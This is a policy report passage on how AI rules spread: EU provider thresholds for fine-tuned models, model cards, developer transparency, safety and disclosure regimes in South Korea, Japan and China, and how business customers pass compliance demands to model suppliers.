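### When does a modified model get a new provider?

Companies often adapt a downloaded model by training it further on their own data, which is called fine-tuning. The Commission treats a company that does this as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission looks for:

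compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original

A third of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3 is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A start-up in Lyon that fine-tuned V3 on a billion tokens of French legal text would use about 2.2 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 5,000 times below that threshold. To become a provider, it would have to train the model on almost five trillion tokens. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet this test, but expects that more will as companies use more compute to modify models.

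If the company doesn't know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it isn't. For a model of V3's size below the systemic-risk tier, the start-up would become a provider after training on about 150 billion tokens instead of five trillion. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore create legal duties for its customers. Many of them could avoid this by estimating the compute from the model's size and the amount of training data, if the developer publishes those figures.

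A company that becomes a provider this way has to document only its own changes. Its training-content summary covers only the data it added, so a reader who wants to know about the rest of the training data needs the original developer's summary, which may not exist. If the company modified a systemic-risk model, it must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

Compute is a poor guide to some of the most worrying changes, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it originally. To hold the person who made such a change responsible as a provider, the Commission would have to rely on its broader test and show that the change had significantly affected the model's systemic risk.

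Small changes can also add up. Suppose ten companies modify a model one after another, and each uses a tenth of the original training compute. The final version has had twice as much compute as the original, but none of the ten companies has crossed the one-third threshold.

### What happens to the model card?

People who download a modified model usually learn about it from its model card, which anyone can copy, edit or leave out. NVIDIA's page for Muse Glimmer handles this well by identifying the model as another company's and linking to Meta's card. Another account on Hugging Face offers a model called Optime-30B with a copy of Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026). If that user has changed the model, Meta's test results may no longer apply to it.

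Some model cards contain almost nothing. The card for Hugging Face's *Muse-1.7b*, a small model unrelated to Meta's, is 31 bytes long and gives only the name of the licence. Liang and colleagues reported in 2024 that 44.2% of the models on Hugging Face had a card. That figure is old, and the number of cards is a poor measure of how much they contain.

EU law only partly fills the gap, because its open-source exemption means many developers don't have to inform the companies that build on their models. A licence can help instead. Meta requires companies that build on Llama to display "Built with Llama". If they use a recent Llama model to train another model that they distribute, they must start the new model's name with "Llama". Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has no such naming rule. This made the model available to European companies but removed a simple way for outsiders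 to trace models derived from it.

### Does openness make developers more transparent?

Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France publish their weights and have written some of the fullest summaries. They are the best evidence that publishing weights goes with fuller summaries. But DeepSeek's V4 is also open-weight, and its summary is among the weakest. Microsoft's open-weight Phi-4 did even worse, and AIAL could not find a summary for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS.

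Comparing open and closed models from the same company removes some of the other differences between developers. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 got the same grades as its closed Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta's Muse Glimmer got the same grades as the closed Muse Spark. OpenAI has published summaries for several closed models but apparently none for GPT-OSS. None of the three companies seems to have disclosed more about its data because it released the weights, though this is a small sample and a company may reuse its wording from one summary to the next.

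A developer's purpose seems to matter more than whether it releases weights, since many companies release weights to attract users but still treat their training data as a trade secret. NVIDIA is a partial exception among large companies, and its open Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models received a B for transparency. It earns most of its money from chips, so it may have less to lose by describing its data.

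## Have developers in Asia taken up these practices?

Developers in South Korea, Japan and China document and test their models, but mostly for domestic reasons. The Korean government scores models in a state contest, Japanese officials encourage companies to file public reports, and Chinese developers must test a chatbot before launching it. The EU's influence is clearest in the training-content summaries of a few Chinese exporters.

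### South Korea's safety duties miss its own developers

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers "high-impact" AI, transparency about generative AI, and the safety of the most powerful models (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a guide by the law firm ZwillGen, says the Act also applies to foreign companies whose AI may affect users in Korea. This makes it a market-access rule like the EU's.

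Under the safety duties in Article 32, a developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, prepare to respond to incidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. BSA (2026), a software trade group, explained in a submission to the ministry that these duties apply only to a model that was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, was built with the most advanced technology, and poses a risk of widespread and significant harm to people's lives, safety or basic rights. California and New York use the same compute threshold.

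Korean developers appear to be far below Korea's compute threshold. SK Telecom trained A.X K1, which has 33 billion parameters active at a time, on about 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold. The company's next model, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters in total, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지* (안 and 서, 2026). If a tenth of them are active at a time, training would cross the EU's threshold at about 24 trillion tokens and Korea's at about 240 trillion. EU rules could therefore require a Korean company to do a safety evaluation well before Korean rules did.

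In August 2026 the ministry consulted on a draft notice that would also require developers to report incidents involving the same models. The first report would be due within 24 hours of learning of an incident, the second within seven days of the first, and a final one within 15 days of the first, with the cause, the scale of the harm and a plan to prevent a repeat. BSA asked the ministry to wait, because a working group has been reviewing the whole Act since March and may replace the compute threshold. It also warned that a vague definition of an incident could lead companies to look for fewer risks so that they have fewer to report. The warning is plausible, though BSA's members include OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, which would prefer lighter rules.

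BSA's complaint about modified models matters more to smaller companies. Under the draft, a company that pushes someone else's model over the compute threshold takes on every Article 32 duty, including for training it had no part in. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP and a customer adds 6 × 10^24 by fine-tuning it. The total passes the 10^26 threshold, so the customer could have to assess risks in training data it has never seen. The EU's guideline for becoming a provider is one-third of the original compute, and this customer would have added only about 6%.

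A foreign company without a Korean address must also appoint a local representative if it meets any of three thresholds, according to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency. These are total revenue of 1 trillion won ($662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of one million users a day in Korea. The AI-revenue threshold is low enough to cover many mid-tier start-ups that the safety duties do not apply to.

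A company that fails to appoint a representative risks a fine of up to 30 million won, about $21,000, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). A representative could easily cost more than the fine, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to hire one. The ministry can also suspend a service that threatens safety, and losing the Korean market would hurt a successful company much more than the fine would.

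The ministry is deferring even the small fines, along with fact-finding investigations, for at least a year in all but exceptional cases. In its own papers, the ministry describes the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite*. Korean developers therefore had almost no fines to fear at home in 2026, so something else must explain whatever they published that year.

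### A state contest and a habit of writing papers

LG, Naver, SK Telecom and the Korean start-up Upstage all describe their models in technical reports. LG's December 2024 report on EXAONE 3.5 gives the number of training tokens and the compute used, a fuller disclosure than DeepSeek made for V4. It also covers a safety test of how the model handles bias, hate and illegal requests, based on a dataset from the National Information Society Agency, a Korean government agency. Naver's April 2024 report on HyperCLOVA X includes tests for toxic language and social bias.

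Both reports came out before the Korean Act and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. They are in English and follow the form of a research paper, which suggests that LG and Naver wrote them mainly for other researchers. Neither safety test measures whether a model could help someone attack a hospital's network or make a weapon.

A government contest to build a domestic foundation model gave Korean developers another reason to test. In August 2026 the government kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped the start-up Motif Technologies, despite Motif's strong benchmark results (Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Of the 100 points in that round, 15 came from an NIA benchmark covering seven fields, including safety and reliability (서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개*). If the fields counted equally, safety was worth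 about two points.

That is a weak incentive, especially since the four teams averaged 13.05 out of 15 on the benchmark and the winner, SK Telecom, scored 13.4. But it meant that a government body tested the safety of all four teams' models, whether or not the teams wanted to sell in Europe.

Korean companies that want to sell in the EU can use a Korean version of the EU's Code of Practice, translated and explained by researchers at Korea's AI Safety Institute (최, 송 and colleagues, *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*). When the AI Office's powers began in August, people in the Korean industry expected little extra effect at home but thought that companies expanding abroad had to respond (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화*). None of the well-known Korean developers has signed the Code, and AIAL has found no training-content summary from LG.

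### Japan relies on publicity

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but it sets no fines for companies. Two voluntary schemes set more specific expectations, one on training data and copyright and the other on how companies manage risk.

Japan's Cabinet Office adopted a code of principles for generative AI on 25 August 2026. It covers companies that develop generative AI or offer it to the public there, including foreign ones. Companies that accept the code notify the government, publish information about a model's design, training and data, and update it every year, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). They can withhold trade secrets. A company that doesn't follow a principle should explain why.

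The code has no penalties, but the Cabinet Office plans to publish a list of the companies that accept it, so customers can see which are missing. According to *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード* (渡邉, 2026), a lawyer's briefing for companies, a company with no process for answering questions from rights holders must explain that it has none and say when it will have one. A company that uses AI only internally is outside the code, but one that adapts a general-purpose model for an industry and sells the result may be covered.

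Japan's code draws partly on European law. The statement of purpose in the December 2025 draft, the Cabinet Office's *Principle-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, cites the EU AI Act's measures on transparency and copyright, along with Japan's code for institutional investors. In the August 2026 draft, *生成ＡＩの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）*, it cites only the investors' code. At a meeting that month, an official explained that people had raised various points about the comparison with the EU, and noted that the Japanese code is only soft law (Japan's Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026)).

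The consultation drew 2,161 comments, 99 of them from companies and other organisations. Some commenters supported matching the EU so that Japan alone would not be at a disadvantage, and others wanted the code to be compulsory (Cabinet Office of Japan, *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見*, 2026). A business association, 新経済連盟 (2026), asked the government to accept what listed companies already publish instead of creating a new format. The final code is too recent to show much about what developers will disclose under it. It is better evidence of a weak form of de jure diffusion, because the Japanese government borrowed the idea of disclosure from the EU but left out the fines.

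### Who files Hiroshima reports?

The second scheme grew out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Companies that follow its code of conduct can answer a public questionnaire, which the OECD has hosted since February 2025. The first version had 39 questions on topics such as risk assessment, security, incidents and the labelling of AI output. By late November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations.

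| Country | Organisations | Reports | Organisations with revenue above about $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11 | 17 | 7 |
| France | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| United States | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| South Korea | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Germany | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| India | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Romania, Luxembourg, Denmark and Israel | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The large Japanese companies that have filed reports with the OECD are NTT, KDDI, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi and Rakuten, and the small ones are Preferred Networks, ABEJA, Ubie and Cognisant. The two Korean filers are Fayston Preparatory School and the company By My Side Labs. LG, Naver, SK Telecom and Upstage have filed nothing. No Chinese developer has filed either, but that may not have been the developers' choice, because the OECD accepts reports only from organisations in eligible jurisdictions.

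Filings closely track government promotion. Japan started the process, and its officials have urged companies to join, saying the reports build trust that leads to business value, according to a record of a Tokyo College (2026) event. All ten French organisations filed in 2026, the year France held the G7 presidency and helped launch a second version of the questionnaire. If access to the EU market were the main motive, French companies would have had as much reason to file in 2025, and at least one of the four big Korean developers would probably have filed by now.

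The second version, released in May 2026, offers multiple-choice answers to attract smaller organisations. At its release, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications counted 57 organisations that had said they would take part. Only 35 had filed that year by late November.

For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to file reports, seven of them Japanese. The reports varied greatly in length and audience. One ran to about 10 pages and another to about 60. Some companies wrote for governments or international bodies, some for business customers, and some for the public. Many found that preparing the report helped their departments coordinate, though several Japanese companies said that explaining the process internally was hard. When the researchers showed participants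 a sample ranking of the reports, some objected strongly.

The OECD checks that a filer is eligible and has answered every question, but according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, it doesn't assess the substance of the answers. It can remove an organisation that hasn't reported for over a year, but SoftBank and Preferred Networks, which last filed in April 2025, were still on the list of reports in November 2026.

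NTT, NEC and Mistral all helped design the questionnaire. NTT and NEC have each filed two reports, but Mistral has filed none.

### NTT in two languages

NTT, the Japanese telecoms group, develops a language model called tsuzumi. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) gives separate answers on documentation, testing and incidents:

- On documentation, NTT keeps track of its training data but doesn't disclose it publicly. Customers receive test results for some of the systems NTT builds for them.
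- On testing, NTT seeks outside testers to attack language models that the public will use. Its own staff check systems for a single organisation. The report contains no results.
- On incidents, NTT keeps internal records of the causes and planned to share cases within the group. It shares information with the government and other AI developers "as appropriate".

NTT bases its definitions of risk on the EU AI Act and Japan's guidelines for business, and it classifies uses of AI with the EU's terms: "unacceptable", "high" and "limited" risk. The group sells IT services in Europe, so it has a practical reason to use these terms everywhere. This is one of the clearest signs of EU influence on a Japanese developer, but it affects how NTT classifies projects more than what it publishes. NTT discloses nothing about its training data, for which the EU requires a public summary.

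Other Japanese exporters describe their methods differently. Rakuten's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) bases its risk categories on Japanese and international standards, such as the American NIST risk framework and the OECD's AI principles. Hitachi's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) begins with the company's own ethical principles.

NTT's report is in English, though a stray Japanese heading meaning "addendum" suggests that staff drafted part of it in Japanese. NTT publishes model announcements in both languages. NTT's (2025) Japanese launch document for tsuzumi 2 explains terms such as fine-tuning for business readers and includes a slide on the growing number of customer enquiries. NTT's (2026) English release on a later update opens with the model's performance on Japanese business documents and its ability to run on a single graphics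 processor. The two documents cover different versions, so they can't be compared line by line. But both promote tsuzumi mainly for work in Japanese, and NTT doesn't seem to have written the English one with European regulators in mind.

Rakuten shows the same gap between company policy and individual models. It has filed two Hiroshima reports, but the four benchmarks footnoted in its March announcement of an open-weight model measured knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following (Rakuten, 2026). A Hiroshima report can describe a whole company's practices without saying how it tested any particular model, whereas the EU's duties apply to each model.

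### China tests for forbidden content

Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required developers to assess and register a generative AI service before offering it to the public in mainland China, if the service could influence public opinion. The rules cover most chatbots but exempt research models and internal tools. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so hundreds of developers, many of them small, have been through the process.

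A technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subverting state power and promoting terrorism to discrimination and copyright infringement. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. Developers also check a sample of their training data for illegal content. A national standard in force since November 2025 largely keeps these tests.

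Western dangerous-capability tests instead measure what a model can do, whether or not it normally refuses. A chatbot that could write a working cyberattack but declines to do so would pass the Chinese test, while testers at OpenAI would record the ability as a danger.

The Chinese test also applies to a service, so developers can pass it partly with keyword filters that sit outside the model. Someone abroad who downloads the weights doesn't get those filters. This helps explain how DeepSeek's models could be legal to offer in China yet do so badly in CAISI's jailbreak test. Chinese testing covers every public chatbot but does little to protect foreigners who run the weights themselves.

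China also has its own labelling rule. Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video, with a visible label in many cases and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The EU's labelling duty began eleven months later, so it wasn't the reason Chinese developers took up labelling. They may now be able to use the same tools in Europe.

China addresses the dangers covered by the EU's Code mostly through guidance. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies made a voluntary domestic pledge to test their models for safety. The framework, the pledge or the EU's Code could have prompted DeepSeek's risk policy of December 2026.

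The home rules may still make it easier to comply abroad, because a developer that has already sampled its training data and recorded its sources has done part of the work for an EU summary. Most Chinese summaries received low grades, which suggests that their developers either kept poor records or chose not to share them.

### Singapore, India and Vietnam

Singapore relies on voluntary frameworks and free testing tools. It consulted from August to October 2026 on how to make AI training more accountable under copyright law, so a documentation requirement is possible but not imminent.

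India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, did not propose a general AI law, though India has since required labels on synthetic media. Infosys, which is mainly an IT services firm, is the only Indian company to have filed Hiroshima reports.

Vietnam has gone furthest, with an AI law that took effect in March 2026 and sorts systems by risk, much as the EU's does. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reports that Australia has also begun work on a law that would require risk assessments and incident reports for advanced AI. The spread of such rules into national law is therefore somewhat stronger than it looked a year or two ago, though rules on frontier AI are as likely to be modeled on American state laws as on the EU's.

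### Do exporters behave differently?

If access to Europe were the main cause, companies that sell there should document and test more than companies that sell only at home. Seven Japanese companies that filed Hiroshima reports in 2025 allow a rough comparison. KDDI and SoftBank earn most of their revenue in Japan, although KDDI also runs data centres in Europe. NTT, Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Rakuten have larger European businesses. By late November 2026, all seven except SoftBank had filed again. Seven companies are too few to show whether those with larger European businesses are more likely to keep filing, but a company clearly doesn't need a large European business to file.

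The three Korean developers' plans differ more than their documents do. LG wants its model to compete with the world's best, SK Telecom is concentrating on Korean industry, and Upstage plans to reach users through the Korean web portal Daum and to add other Asian languages. All three publish technical reports and took the same government safety test. SK Telecom and Upstage would have had reasons to document and test their models even without the EU's AI Act.

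Hundreds of Chinese services have passed China's tests, but AIAL has found EU training-content summaries from only four Chinese providers. AIAL checks only models it thinks need a summary, so it would probably miss a summary from a company that sells only in China. But a company with no European users has no obvious reason to fill in the EU template, and Chinese law doesn't require it to publish anything equivalent. Research habits can't explain the summaries either, because DeepSeek had published detailed technical papers for years without one.

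There is no sign of incident reporting practices spreading across borders in any of these countries. Korea's proposed duty would cover only models larger than any that a Korean developer is known to have trained, NTT mentions no particular incident in its report, and Chinese developers report to Chinese authorities. A developer with reporting duties in both South Korea and France would have to follow two sets of deadlines.

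## Do business customers pass the rules on to suppliers?

A developer with few legal duties of its own may still have to document its model because a customer needs the information. The EU's AI Act creates this demand for high-risk uses such as credit scoring, but the duty to put such demands into contracts will matter only from December 2027, when the delayed high-risk rules start to apply. So far, few large companies publish policies for checking the AI they buy.

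### From a bank to a model developer

Suppose a bank in Warsaw buys software that helps decide who gets a loan. A company in Lyon makes the software and builds it on a language model from a developer in Toronto. Once the high-risk rules apply, the bank's need for information could reach Toronto like this:

1. The bank must follow the software's instructions, have trained staff oversee it and assess how it affects applicants' rights. To do this it has to know the software's limits, so it asks for them in its contract with the Lyon company.
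2. The Lyon company must manage the software's risks, check its data, and show that it is accurate and secure. It can test the finished product, but only the Toronto developer knows how it trained the model and what faults it found.
3. The Lyon company and the developer sign an agreement on what the developer will provide.
4. The developer prepares the documents. When an insurer in Chicago asks similar questions a year later, the developer can send most of them again at almost no cost.

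The practice spreads beyond the EU only if customers elsewhere, such as an insurer in Chicago, also get the documents. A ministry that uses AI to decide who qualifies for benefits could start the same process.

The agreement between the Lyon company and the developer is compulsory. Article 25 of the AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in writing the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*). The amended text lists AI models among the things a supplier might provide.

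Article 25 exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not of general-purpose models. This partly reverses the open-source exemption in Article 53. If the Lyon company used an open-weight model from DeepSeek instead, DeepSeek might have no obligations to ordinary customers who build on the model, but it would still need a written agreement covering the loan software.

Getting that agreement could be hard, because anyone can download the weights without contacting DeepSeek. In *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a study published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, makers of high-risk systems said they had trouble getting compliance information, particularly for open-source models. The study drew on 15 interviews and a workshop, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

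Some of the demand doesn't depend on the high-risk rules. According to the European Commission, Article 53 already entitles companies that "intend to" build on a model to information about it, so a customer can ask before choosing a supplier. The AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII* sets the minimum information required, which includes the model's intended tasks, design and licence, and the type and origin of its training data, but not the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

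Banks already had other reasons to question suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required their contracts with technology companies to include terms such as help during an incident and, for critical services, a right to inspect the supplier. A bank's lawyers can add questions about AI to a process they already run.

### What customers want to know

Business demand is likely to spread documentation and reliability testing much further than tests for dangerous abilities. A bank wants to know whether a model invents facts, treats some applicants unfairly or obeys instructions hidden in a loan application, but it has little reason to ask whether the model could help make a nerve agent. Resistance to hidden instructions is an exception, because it matters to both the bank and public safety.

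Contracts could also extend incident reporting to suppliers. According to Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, the maker of a high-risk system may need its suppliers' help to monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. The Lyon company might therefore require the Toronto developer to tell it about serious faults that affect the loan software, even if the developer's model is too small for the Act's own reporting duty.

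In the four-option model, if a customer won't sign without the documents, the penalty for ignoring its request is immediate and almost certain, because the developer loses the sale. By The Future Society's estimates, a €50,000 profit from a contract would more than cover a model's documents, but only about a tenth of a full safety evaluation.

A mid-tier developer is probably more responsive to this pressure than a frontier one. Losing a small software company in Lyon would matter little to OpenAI, but it might seriously hurt a start-up with 40 business customers. Still, a small customer has less influence than a bank, and a developer can decide that serving high-risk customers is too much work.

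### Where requests get stuck

The customer may have no contract with the model's developer. Many companies get their models through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, which host models from outside developers. Schnurr points out that the maker of a high-risk system then has an agreement with the cloud company but perhaps none with the developer. Microsoft's Copilot raises a similar problem because it runs on OpenAI's models. A company that builds on Copilot would have to ask Microsoft for information about the models, and Microsoft may not have all of it.

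AI agents complicate this further. An agent that assesses loan applications might search the web or call an outside service, and the company behind that service might never learn that its data influenced a high-risk decision. Getting a written agreement from every such company seems unrealistic.

Article 25 also does not define what information is "necessary". It lets the AI Office recommend standard contract terms, but companies would not have to use them. Schnurr warns that suppliers who find the duty vague or excessive may refuse to let high-risk customers use their products, which could deprive customers such as hospitals of useful tools. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, had support from Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in keeping such duties light. The warning is still credible, since Meta and Tencent have already kept models out of all of Europe.

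If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the law normally requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, explain known faults and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one. A developer that sells a general office chatbot could add that statement to its terms and lose very few sales.

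Schnurr also wants regulators to avoid turning the high-risk duties into "de facto general requirements" for suppliers. Limiting the duties this way would spare suppliers work but also limit how far the practices spread. If the Toronto developer prepares information only for customers with high-risk products, the insurer in Chicago may not receive it.

### What large companies disclose

The broadest evidence on these customers comes from Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). The researchers used a language model to record only what 2,972 companies explicitly stated in their public documents. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct their entries.

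Most of the companies use AI rather than develop it. The sample includes 338 companies in materials, 328 utilities and 278 energy companies, compared with 355 in information technology, many of which make chips or other hardware. The researchers also favoured companies with high stock-market values and large workforces, so start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere were unlikely to qualify. The study is therefore mainly evidence about potential customers of mid-tier developers.

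The numbers of companies below are approximate, except for impact assessments.

| What the company publicly reports | Companies | Share of sample |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 1,300 | 43.7% |
| Any impact assessment of its AI | 836 | 28% |
| Following a named AI governance framework | 390 | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 370 | 12.4% |
| Following the EU AI Act in particular | 205 | 7% |
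| A register of its AI models | 80 | 2.7% |
| Following ISO/IEC standards on AI | 40 | 1.3% |

Of the companies that named a framework, 53% cited the AI Act and 12% cited the American NIST framework. But those citing the AI Act make up only about one in fourteen of all the companies.

The Foundation later looked at where these companies were based. Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026) reports that this analysis covered 2,973 companies and that 47% of those citing the Act had their headquarters outside the EU, which would be about 96 companies. It also gives a citation rate of roughly 28% for Asia. This probably means that Asian companies made up 28% of the non-EU group, or about 27 companies, because 28% of all the Asian companies in the sample would be more than cited the Act worldwide. On that reading, only about 2% of the 1,279 Asian companies in the sample cited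 the Act.

The Act covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU, and some whose systems' output people use there. Many of the non-EU companies that Euronews describes as having no legal obligation to follow the Act therefore do have one. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, in The Brussels Times, reports that the United States had the most non-EU companies citing the Act. Large American companies often have European customers, so their citing the Act may only show that they intend to obey it in Europe.

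A company can also state that it follows the Act without testing a model or questioning its suppliers. More than two-fifths of the companies reported an AI strategy, but only about an eighth reported a human oversight policy. Even among the 836 that reported an impact assessment, 71.3% did not disclose an oversight policy.

Two of the study's measures concern suppliers more directly. Among companies with an AI strategy, 24% reported a policy for checking the quality of training data, including the data behind AI they buy. About one in five of these companies had a policy on sharing data with outside AI suppliers. Each group is about a tenth of the full sample or less.

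Regional differences give little sign that the AI Act has changed how companies buy AI. About 15% of companies in Europe had a policy on training data, similar to the share in North America, Australasia and Britain. About 18% of companies in Australasia and Britain had a policy on sharing data with AI suppliers, compared with 12% or less in the rest of Europe. Europe did better on matters the GDPR already covered. In Europe and Britain, 25% of companies let people have their data deleted and stop AI systems from processing it, compared with 16% worldwide. The AI Act's high-risk duties might have a similar effect once they are in force.

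Companies may also ask more of their suppliers than they publicly disclose. In a passage on large American companies, Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO put the share that formally assess the risks of outside suppliers' models at 67%. That is several times what the public documents suggest, though the measures differ and companies may exaggerate in surveys. A risk assessment leads to documentation only if the customer asks the developer for facts and will go elsewhere if it doesn't get them.

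### Certificates and standard contracts

Instead of writing its own questions, a customer can ask a supplier for a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI, including how it should assign responsibility, assess risks and deal with suppliers. A company that meets the standard can hire an outside auditor to certify that it does, and can show the same certificate to customers in different countries.

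The certificate covers the developer's management process, so it doesn't show that a particular model is safe. It also doesn't replace the information that the Act requires, so the Lyon company would still need to know about the Toronto model's training data and faults even if the developer held a certificate.

About 40 companies in the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO sample cited ISO/IEC standards on AI, which include 42001. That count is a poor guide to how many mid-tier developers hold certificates, because the sample includes hardly any of them and a company can cite a standard without being audited.

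A developer can meet its business customers' demands without meeting all its legal duties. IBM, for example, obtained ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its Granite models in 2025, but AIAL has found no EU training-content summary for any of them. The certificate helps IBM reassure business customers, who may never have asked for the public summary.

In March 2025, procurement experts working with the European Commission published updated standard clauses that public bodies can use when buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The lighter clauses could add documentation requirements to purchases that Article 25 doesn't cover, but public bodies don't have to use them.

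Governments outside Europe also make demands of AI suppliers. In December 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget, carrying out a presidential order on ideological bias in AI, told federal agencies to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as a model card and an acceptable-use policy. A Canadian developer with both American and European government customers might write one model card for both, and it would be hard to tell which customers' demands had prompted it.

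A cloud marketplace could have more influence than any single customer. If Amazon or Microsoft required a document for each model it listed, every developer that wanted to sell there would have to write one, and customers in any country could use it. Marketplaces could also weaken demand for these documents if customers accept the marketplace's general assurances and stop asking developers for details.

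### Do customers make developers open?

IBM and WRITER, which sell mainly to businesses, had the two highest scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Their customers may have pushed them to disclose more. Alternatively, companies that already kept good records may have chosen to sell to businesses because those records gave them an advantage.

Business customers can't be the only influence on how open a developer is. Mistral and Cohere both sell heavily to companies and governments, but Mistral scored poorly in the Index, and both companies' training-content summaries have mediocre grades.

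Customers could still have a large effect that the Index doesn't capture. A bank can get a detailed file under a confidentiality agreement, and then has no reason to want it published. The developer may prefer sharing it privately, because that satisfies the customer without helping rivals or copyright lawyers. Researchers would have better evidence if they could compare what a developer documented, including what it shared privately, before and after it moved from consumer to business sales.

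### Buyers who look at other things

Many customers choose a model for reasons unrelated to its documentation. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, write that German public bodies rarely compare models systematically and often choose one because of media coverage of a new release or a preference for a German supplier. They base this on their experience working with public bodies for Bundesdruckerei, the German state printing company, rather than on a survey.

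A preference for local suppliers can weaken the incentive to document well. A European Commission report advises public bodies to use procurement to strengthen European suppliers and "EU digital sovereignty", according to *Reading Between the Lines*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. A French developer with thin documentation might then win a contract over a Korean one with thorough documentation. The Korean company would learn that better documentation doesn't necessarily bring in European customers.

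Price can also outweigh documentation. A company that wants a model to sort emails could save a lot by choosing DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was far cheaper to run than Claude Opus 4.5 in UK AISI's hacking test. Sorting emails isn't normally a high-risk use, so Article 25 wouldn't require the company to get any information from DeepSeek.

The same is true of much everyday government work. Dalerci and colleagues test models on summarising documents, answering questions and identifying topics, tasks that often fall outside the high-risk category. Their benchmark also rates 39 models on hallucination, energy use, political values and how open the developer is. Officials can therefore easily take openness into account without negotiating with each developer, but no rule requires them to choose a model that scores well on it.
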